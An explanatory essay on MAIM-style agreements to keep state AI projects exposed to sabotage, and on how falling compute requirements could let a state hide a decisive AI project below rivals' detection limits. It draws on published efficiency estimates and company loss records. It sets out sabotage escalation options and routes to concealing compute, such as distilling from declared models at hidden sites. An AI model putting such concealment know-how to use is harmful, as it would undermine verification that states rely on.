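# How algorithmic efficiency shrinks the chips, power and sites that strategic AI projects need

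## Agreements that keep AI projects exposed, and why their size matters

An exposure agreement is a deal in which rival states keep their AI projects visible to each other and open to attack or shutdown. So far it is only a proposal. It depends on the size of the data centers needed to make the most advanced AI models, which draw as much electricity as a large city and are too big to hide or armor easily. Each side could therefore watch the other's biggest projects and stop them if it had to.

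That fact may not last, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same results with less computation, which means fewer chips, less power and a smaller building. At some point a state could sign the agreement, leave its giant data centers in full view, and do its most important AI work at a site nobody is monitoring. The value of such an agreement depends on how soon that becomes possible.

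### The terms

Training is the process that produces a model. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, step by step, until it performs well, for example at predicting the next word of an unfamiliar text. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, whether one chatbot is answering a question or ten thousand copies of a model are writing code all night. Both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Multiplying 2.5 by 4.1 is one FLOP. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it.

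Computing hardware is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, defines one H100-equivalent (H100e) as computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100. A chip twice as fast counts as 2 H100e. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so two estimates of the same site can differ by a factor of two just because they use different number formats. At the 16-bit rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 about 3,200 years. A million H100s running at peak speed would take a little over a day, though real chips don't sustain that speed for a whole run.

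Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach a given capability with less compute. Say an older method needed 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a newer one needs 10^25. A developer can then reach that score with a tenth of the chips, or with the same chips in a tenth of the time.

The last term, decisive capability, is the vaguest. It means a level of AI capability that would give its holder a lasting strategic advantage. One example is the ability to build a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. This example comes from *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Nobody knows how much compute a decisive capability would take, or whether AI will ever confer one, but the possibility matters as long as governments think it might.

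### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument for keeping projects exposed is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

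MAIM is first of all a prediction by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that if one state comes close to building AI vastly more capable than anyone else's, its rivals will disable the project before it finishes. The rivals have a strong reason to do this, because the state could dominate them if it kept control of the AI, and they would be in danger anyway if it lost control. Every government can work this out in advance, so none can count on completing such a project undisturbed, and racing for it loses much of its appeal.

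The ways to disable a rival's AI project form an escalation ladder. Covert sabotage is near the bottom. An insider or a hacker tampers with a training run so that the model performs worse, ideally without anyone noticing. Overt cyberattacks come next, followed by physical attacks on data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats MAIM as one possible future among several, adds attacks on the supply chains for AI chips. Wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI are at the top. The ladder is meant to let a state show it is serious with a small attack and leave its rival a chance to back down.

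To make the standoff less dangerous, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also recommend, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, talks about where the red lines are, inspections and other forms of verification, and restraint in hardening AI projects against sabotage. The red line they care about most is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs with no humans in the loop. They expect a recursion to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

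MAIM depends on finding the AI project it threatens, which the comparison with nuclear deterrence obscures. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, so a state can deter an enemy whose missiles it has never located, because it knows where the cities are. MAIM threatens to destroy the project itself before it succeeds, which strategists call deterrence by denial, so the attacker has to know where the project is. Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to answer critics who fault MAIM for lacking a reliable second strike, and they rightly argue that it doesn't need one.

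### Why a state would agree to stay vulnerable

Leaving your most valuable project open to attack sounds like a strange thing to agree to. The case for it is about timing.

Suppose state A learns that state B might reach a decisive capability in a year. If B's data center stands in open country, with its power lines and cooling plant in view, A can wait. An attack in month eleven would work about as well as one today, and by then A will know more, or B may have stopped. But if B is moving its chips into a mountain and will finish in two months, A will then lose its ability to stop the project. A has to decide whether to attack before then, on thin evidence. B knows this, so it digs faster or considers attacking A first. Exposure removes this deadline, so if both sides are exposed, neither has to strike early to be safe.

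In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses against each other's missiles so that neither would come to believe it could attack and survive the retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang draw a parallel to this treaty and suggest similar understandings against hardening AI projects. An agreement to keep projects exposed could be as weak as a tacit habit of not burying data centers. A treaty with declared sites and inspectors would be stronger, and the proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* goes as far as mutual destruction of compute if the deal collapses.

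Each state gives up its chance of winning outright in exchange for protection against losing, a trade that appeals more to the side that is behind. Discussing a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would only warn each other of large training runs, Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that a state that expects its lead to become a durable monopoly has little reason to accept monitoring. This is a problem for MAIM because it assumes that a lead could become permanent. A leading government should therefore be less willing to sign an exposure agreement the more firmly it believes the argument for one.

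Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that, in their account, the leader doesn't really get to choose. Rivals can sabotage its project whether or not it signs, and it does better with rules than without them. This reply seems right to me, but only if the leader's project is in fact vulnerable. A leader that can do the work in a place its rivals will never find has nothing to gain from the rules.

MIRI's critique disputes a different claim, that sabotage can stop a project at all. Developers watch their training runs closely, so they would probably notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's uranium program, is the model for a cyberattack that breaks hardware, and MIRI estimates that it destroyed perhaps 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Bombs would also reach only some of the chips if they were spread across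 many sites. Sabotage would then only delay the project, and a delay may not deter a government that thinks world dominance is at stake. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without permanently stopping a project, because guarding against sabotage takes resources away from a rival's research. Which argument is stronger depends on how the project is laid out. A year's delay is plausible if one strike can destroy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips at a single site, but much less so if the strike destroys only a twentieth of them.

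*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible, leaving only the threat of missiles. The paper describes this situation as dangerously unstable. Physical size would also matter most then, because a missile strike requires knowing a project's location, and larger sites are easier to find.

### What makes a large site easy to find and hit

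Hendrycks and Khoja explicitly assume that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers so large and so hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so a site that draws hundreds of megawatts has to release hundreds of megawatts of heat into the air or water, even if it is buried under concrete. As a result, an adversary can "locate, measure, and degrade" a nation's AI, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

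Civilians already locate and measure AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows the construction of one in Memphis, Tennessee, largely from satellite images. In September 2025 the analysts counted 121 air-cooled chillers beside the building, enough to support about 200 megawatts. Several gas turbines already stood just across the state border in Mississippi. Over the following months the analysts saw arrays of large fans go up next to the building and more turbines arrive. Their estimate of the power available to the chips and other computing hardware rose from 239 megawatts in January 2026 to 946 in June.

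Drone attacks have already degraded data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense institute RUSI. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the attacks took the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments. Cheap drones were enough to close these commercial cloud sites, though a government that thought its survival depended on a data center would defend it better.

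The strongest objection to this approach is that AI progress may happen outside large data centers. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that a state watching chips and data centers can miss advances in algorithms. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025. It cost considerably less than American frontier models and needed much less infrastructure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had anticipated the problem but deferred it, writing that AI-assisted verification could address it in a "far future" when AI development needs less computing. Arnold objects that this makes the scheme depend on tools that don't exist yet. Neither he nor they estimate how far off that future is.

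### The largest sites today

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (updated November 6, 2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW, then OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures exclude cooling, so Epoch AI by default multiplies them by 1.2 to 1.4 to estimate a whole facility's peak power. It expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

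The order changes when sites are ranked by computing capacity, because chips differ in how much work they do per watt. Colossus 2 is the largest, with an estimated 1.11 million H100e that cost $35.8 billion. Its power works out to about 850 watts per H100e. Three companies share the site (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor), so the world's largest single project may well use less computing capacity than the largest site has.

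The largest AI site had computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 MW in 2028.

China's projects are much smaller than America's. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which works out to about 78,000 H100e. Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January. An exposure agreement between the two countries would therefore start with the American projects as the bigger targets.

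Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centers had more than 60 sites in July 2026, some of them still under construction. Together they account for about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed in the world, by the figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). So the best public list leaves out close to three quarters of the world's AI compute. Most of that compute is surely legitimate, and intelligence agencies know of sites that Epoch AI does not. But a state that wanted to hide a project would have many other sites to hide it among.

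### From a capability to a building

Whether a hidden project could reach a decisive capability depends on how much computation it needs and how likely it is to be found. The capability takes a certain number of operations, which require a certain number of chips running for a certain time. The chips draw power and give off heat, so they need one or more sites that can handle both, and each site has some chance of being found. Algorithmic progress reduces the number of operations, and the other requirements and the chance of being found shrink roughly in proportion.

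Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a decisive capability required all of Colossus 2's chips for half a year. If better algorithms cut the requirement tenfold, the project could finish in the same time with about 111,000 H100e drawing 95 MW. Epoch AI stops looking for American sites below roughly 100 MW, and smaller ones are harder to find. A hundredfold cut would reduce the requirement to 11,000 H100e and 9.5 MW, and a thousandfold cut would reduce the power to less than 1 MW. At some point in these reductions, the project would fall below the detection limit, the smallest facility that the other side can expect to find.

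The growth of the largest data centers therefore doesn't ensure that exposure agreements will keep working. These agreements depend on how large an AI project must be to be decisive, and that minimum can fall every year even as the largest site keeps doubling in size. The minimum also depends on what counts as decisive. If it means a lead over the other side, a small hidden project needs more capability as everyone's open projects improve. If it means a fixed capability, such as being able to disable a particular arsenal, the hidden project only has to wait for the algorithms to get good enough.

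## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from about 2x to about 60x per year, so it is uncertain how long a hidden project would have to wait. A hundredfold reduction would take almost seven years at 2x and a little over one year at 60x. Some of the gap between estimates comes from poor data, but more comes from people using the same name for different quantities.

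### How researchers measure the rate

Researchers can't tell how efficient a model's training was from that model alone, so they compare models from different years, usually in one of two ways.

One is to fit a scaling law with a time term. A scaling law is a formula, worked out from many training runs, for how pretraining loss falls as a model gets bigger and trains on more text. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, began with a standard scaling law:

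L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict every next word. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Raising N or D lowers the loss, but with diminishing returns.

In Ho and colleagues' version, a newer model behaves as though it had more parameters and more text than it really has, and each bonus grows by a constant percentage every year. They fit the percentages that best account for the losses of old and new models together. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two bonuses multiply. If each doubles every 16 months, their product doubles every 8 months.

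That product is the efficiency gain in the definition of effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × g^t

where g is the yearly efficiency gain and t is the number of years since a reference date. Take g = 3 and a reference date of 2024. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 then has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so it should do as well as a run nine times its size would have done in 2024. The same formula gives the saving for somebody who only wants to match an old result. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would take a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10^25, in 2026.

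The other way needs no formula. You take a score that a past model reached and look for later models that reached it with less compute. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020, in work that Ho and colleagues describe. They rebuilt publicly available models and found that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, by then took 44 times less compute. This method is limited by which models exist. Developers rarely try to match a three-year-old model exactly with as little compute as possible, so the least compute anyone has used to reach a given score may be well above the minimum needed.

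### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Frontier progress is the yearly efficiency gain at the largest scale, where new capabilities first appear. Researchers can measure catch-up progress directly from the compute needed to match old scores. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it depends on how well 2022's methods would perform with 2026's compute, and nobody has trained that model. Researchers estimate the answer by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating to larger scales.

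Catch-up progress is probably the faster of the two. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and often knows roughly how the leader reached it. The follower can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of the leader's stronger one. Those outputs are much better training material than what is available on the internet, and the compute used to create the stronger model isn't counted in the smaller model's total.

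This is awkward for an exposure agreement. Suppose a state has a model in its declared data center that is very good at finding flaws in military software. The rival can watch that data center and, if it comes to that, bomb it. So the state wants a second copy of the capability somewhere else. Its hidden project can draw on years of catch-up progress, and it has a willing teacher, since the state owns the declared model and can generate as much training material from it as it likes. (If the state merely wanted to run the same model at the hidden site, it could carry the files there on a disk and skip the training altogether.)

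A hidden project that wants to be first to reach a capability is in a worse position. It can still distill from the best existing model, but that only gets it as far as existing capabilities. To go further, it has to rely on frontier progress.

### The estimates for 2012 to 2025

Ho and colleagues gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, with 25 from their own tests. All the models were tested on the same few collections of text, taken from Wikipedia and from Penn Treebank, an older standard test set. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means it fell by a factor of just under 3 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They tried around 90 versions of the formula behind this estimate and chose one that was good at predicting results left out of the fit, which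 gives some protection against fitting noise.

The commonly quoted figure of threefold a year comes from data that end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. Post-training, the work developers do afterward to make a model better at actual tasks, has since become a large part of what makes models capable.

An experiment gives an even lower number. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took published training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP per model, better data cut the compute needed by 12.0x over the six years, and better recipes cut it by 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44x, or about 1.9x a year.

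There are good reasons to think this figure is too low. Patel and Han could use only published methods, and the leading companies publish little. Their models were also tiny, trained with about a ten-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run, and some efficiency gains are larger at larger scale. Patel and Han also think that model research mattered mostly because it made bigger training runs possible, an effect their experiment could not measure.

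Benchmarks that test what a model can do, rather than how well it predicts text, point to a faster rate. But a good benchmark is useful for only a year or two. Old models score near zero on new tests and new models score near 100% on old ones, so there is often no single test on which to compare them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that every model has a capability C, that every benchmark has a difficulty D, and that a model's score depends on C − D, with a score of 50% when the two are equal. They estimated every C and D at once from 1,324 scores across 179 models, much as chess ratings let you compare players who have never met. They then used the scale to estimate efficiency gains and found a rate higher than the earlier 3x but broadly consistent with it.

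The highest figures come from an analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, posted in December 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The author combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), the author picked out every model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model had needed, and fitted a line through those models. The line's slope gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that level fell.

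The slopes vary widely. Of the nine levels the author gave any weight, six imply a fall of between 9x and 26x a year, while the level of 45 implies 30,000x. The slope for that level is based on only six models, all released within seven months of each other, and the method extrapolates their trend to a full year. The average slope, using the author's weights, is 57x a year, which the author rounds to 60x. The median is 16x, and the weighted average would drop to about 25x without the level of 45.

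In the comments, a critic argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for weaker methods by using more compute. The next model to match an inefficient one will look like a breakthrough. The author reran the numbers without the two models and got an average of 44x and an unchanged median of 16x. The critic conceded that point but still thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely.

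The critic's and the author's forecasts, however, were close. The critic took a DeepSeek model from September 2025 that had used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and guessed that a year later somebody would match its score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. The author thought that quite likely. The author's overall forecast for the next year of catch-up progress was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x, which is fairly wide given how uncertain the evidence is.

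### Why the estimates differ

Three things push benchmark-based estimates above loss-based ones, and they matter very differently to somebody trying to hide a project.

Benchmark questions and answers leak onto the internet and end up in training data, and this contamination raises the scores of later models. Developers also tune their models toward the tests that customers look at. A later model can therefore match an earlier one's score with a fraction of the compute while being less capable. A hidden project gains nothing from these inflated scores, because they don't reflect an ability to do strategic tasks such as disabling an arsenal.

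Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. This can raise scores a great deal for modest extra training compute, but each answer then takes more inference compute, which offsets some of the apparent saving. The extra inference matters little to a project that needs its model to find one flaw in one system, but a project that wants to run ten thousand AI researchers around the clock might still need a large data center.

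Distillation saves compute for anyone who already has a capable model to use as a teacher. It should not count as progress at the frontier, but estimates of what a state could do in secret should include it, because the state could use its declared models to train secret ones.

The data also omit many of the best models, because the leading companies no longer publish how much compute they use. This could bias the estimates in either direction. The LessWrong author suspects that including OpenAI's o1 would have made some of the slopes gentler. The critic expected the missing models to make the estimates too low in general, since some of the most efficient models are probably among them.

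A more recent result suggests that large savings are still available. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the coding company Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model before post-training, with about 50 times fewer FLOP, in a run that cost around half a million dollars. The comparison measures how well the two models predict text, so contaminated exam questions and long reasoning can't explain the result as they might a benchmark score. The saving isn't a yearly rate, because Magic had been accumulating improvements over an unstated period and DeepSeek's recipe may not have been the best available when Magic beat it. But the result does show that one company's methods can be far ahead of what outsiders can measure.

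### The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic published

The yearly estimates above all stop in 2025. The newest evidence comes from the companies' own records of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 so that developers could start to agree on a shared measure of progress.

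OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026) explains how to compute it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. You show the model the beginning of a passage and look up the probability it gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). You then take the negative natural logarithm of that probability and average over all the tokens. A token that the model gave a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, rising to 1.39 if the probability was 25%.

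OpenAI measured 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, fitted two joined straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The speedup could be anywhere from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

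*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could have distorted the earlier slope and therefore the ratio. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact, and a change that continues across several models does look more like a real improvement than a quirk of the test.

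### Why the loss records don't reveal efficiency

Loss depends on effective compute, which is physical compute times algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI published the losses without the compute used to reach them, so a faster fall in loss could come from faster algorithmic progress, faster growth in physical compute, or both.

Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold rise in effective compute lowers log-perplexity on OpenAI's code by 0.1. A fall of 0.156 a year would then mean that effective compute was growing 36x a year. If OpenAI increased its physical compute fivefold a year, efficiency must have improved about 7x a year; if tenfold, 3.6x; and if 36-fold, not at all. All three cases would produce the same curve. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the x-axis, which would mostly settle how much of the gain came from efficiency.

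OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its later GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-4.5 reached its loss at least partly by being much larger than the models released around it. The published losses are consistent with GPT-5.5 having used a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute, which would be impressive catch-up progress, or the same amount, which would mean there was none.

The break in early 2026 also has a more mundane possible explanation, which the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls the null hypothesis to beat. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it released a model with the internal name Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned in the meantime, and used a large amount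 of spare computing capacity on the result. The timing of the break would then reflect when OpenAI put its progress to use, and the progress itself could have been steady throughout.

It is a good null hypothesis. Averaged across METR's two slopes for the whole period since GPT-3.5, log-perplexity fell by between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, about double the old slope. A backlog also runs out, so a few models don't justify projecting the 2026 slope far into the future. The savings would last, though, because once a developer has worked out how to train with less compute, anyone with access to the method can keep using it, whether the knowledge arrived gradually or in a single spring.

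Anthropic's loss curve is a partial check on this. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published it on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in response to OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, as you would expect if only OpenAI had a backlog. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain any speedup at Anthropic, so gw's explanation could still account for that. The companies used different text, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, and Anthropic's curve has the same ambiguity about compute.

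### Why capability indices show no such break

The two main indices of AI capability show no break in trend when OpenAI's loss began to plunge. These are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds with the method of joining benchmarks described above, and METR's own index, which appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Both might have been expected to rise faster if models suddenly got much better at predicting text in 2026.

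In a research note of December 5, which Techkoll summarizes, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible reason. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long answer. A model that uses thousands of tokens of reasoning well can beat one that answers straight away, even when their pretraining losses are the same. Neither index limits the length of answers, so progress in using long answers can lift both indices while the loss barely moves. OpenAI's mix of the two kinds of progress has changed over the years. The note is an early hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less than its full reports.

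Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point difference is large, given that the best models on Epoch AI's list took nearly eleven months, from April 2025 to March 2026, to gain about 12 points. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so pretraining loss does not measure its effect.

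Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and while OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI also compared four measures of capability and found no acceleration in one of them. That measure came from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such work. The test also gives a model less room to raise its score with more effort.

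So pretraining contributed little to the indices' quick rise from 2024 to 2025, but accounted for more of the progress in 2026. The indices could look smooth throughout if progress from other sources slowed as progress from pretraining sped up. Neither loss nor benchmark scores fully show how the compute needed for a given capability changes. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, and benchmark scores mix savings in training compute with the use of more compute for inference.

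### What AI-led research could do to the rate

AI now helps find better algorithms, which could make every past estimate of how fast compute needs fall too low. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

If research runs twice as fast, two years of progress fit into one, so a yearly gain of 3x becomes 9x and a gain of 10x becomes 100x. In general, a yearly gain of g becomes g^s when progress speeds up by a factor of s. Even a moderate speed-up would shorten the time a hidden project has to wait.

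Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor, however, because testing an idea means training models, which takes compute and time however quickly the code was written. If half of a project's calendar time goes to thinking and programming and half to waiting for experiments, AI that makes the first half four times faster cuts the total to 62.5% of what it was, a speed-up of 1.6x. At that pace, an efficiency gain of 3x a year becomes about 6x. A hidden project has little compute for experiments, so it benefits less, unless the state runs them at the declared site and takes only the results to the hidden one.

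Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are rough. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of around 2x in one study and around 4x at Anthropic, and both sources advise a lot of caution about the numbers. Anthropic has also reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies an individual speed-up above 2x. The gap between the two figures suggests that lines of code are a poor measure of research productivity. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress very much.

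The most relevant evidence about a whole company is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal evidence and concluded that Anthropic's progress had accelerated. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user who replotted the published data, METR also said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The loss curves lack this information. If capability growth speeds up and compute growth does not, something about the methods, the data or the people must be improving faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

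dprkay accepts that the pace is now about double what it was but thinks it was closer to 1.5x for much of 2026. The data also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a smaller change in slope. And AI is one possible cause among several. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers is growing 1.5x to 2x a year, and two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor.

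The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running notes begun that year, disputes that AI-led research is driving a general acceleration. OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI-led research were driving a general acceleration, one would expect the frontier to have sped up twice by now, but it hasn't, and each company has sped up only once. The simpler explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning gave both companies the same boost, and Anthropic got it later.

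That seems the better account of progress so far, but it is of little use for predicting 2027. Patel and Han, following a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, note that an automated researcher could find improvements to training data by trial and error, repeatedly changing the data, training a small model and checking its score. Better data accounted for most of the efficiency gain they measured, so an AI that is good at this work would be good at the part that has mattered most, at least at small scale.

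### A low, middle and high rate

The evidence supports a range of rates for catch-up progress and no single figure. Three values cover most of it.

The low rate is 3x a year. It assumes that the trend Ho and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023 continues, that most of the faster fall measured on benchmarks reflects contamination or inference, and that AI-led research does little more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

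The middle rate is 10x, which is the LessWrong median of 16x lowered to account for contaminated tests and for compute that has moved from training to inference. It is also a little below the 13x that the author and the critic both found plausible.

The high rate is 60x. It is doubtful as a description of 2023 to 2025 because it depends so heavily on one score level. It is easier to defend as a forecast, because a rate of 10x becomes about 60x if progress speeds up by a factor of 1.8, and METR's assessment of Anthropic points to an acceleration of roughly that size.

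| Rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed halves every | What a 10^26 FLOP capability needs after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3x | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Middle | 10x | 3.6 months | 10^24 FLOP |
| High | 60x | 2.0 months | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |

The actual rate could be even higher than the high rate, since the 80% interval in the LessWrong post goes up to 200x. All three rates assume that the hidden project is reproducing an existing capability and has access to the best methods. A project trying to reach a new capability first will probably be nearer the low rate, because nobody has yet shown how to do it.

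## Which savings a small project can use

The yearly rates above are averages across many developers, most of whom used more compute every year. A hidden project would have a limited number of chips, so it might save less than the average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that improvements between 2012 and 2023 saved only about 20x for a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, but 3,360x for one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. If hidden projects' savings are near the lower figure, exposure agreements are safer than the averages suggest.

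### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues' rate of just under 3x a year compounds to about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. To find the inventions responsible, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had saved less than 2x each. Together they saved 7.9x over the older kind of model, less than the 21.7x found by multiplying the individual savings. Adding rough estimates for things they couldn't test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76x, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

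They then trained two designs at a range of sizes. One was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The other was the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which looks back at all the earlier tokens at once. The models were tiny, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. In both designs the loss fell in a regular way as compute rose:

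L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, 1.9 is the part of it that no model can remove, C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent a was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, an LSTM needs about 24 times more compute to match the improvement a transformer gets from 10 times more. So the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4x with every tenfold increase in compute.

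Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide their compute between a bigger model and more training text, cut it by another factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together by 2.6. Because these gains multiply, the researchers compare them by their logarithms. On that measure, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain and Chinchilla scaling for 16%.

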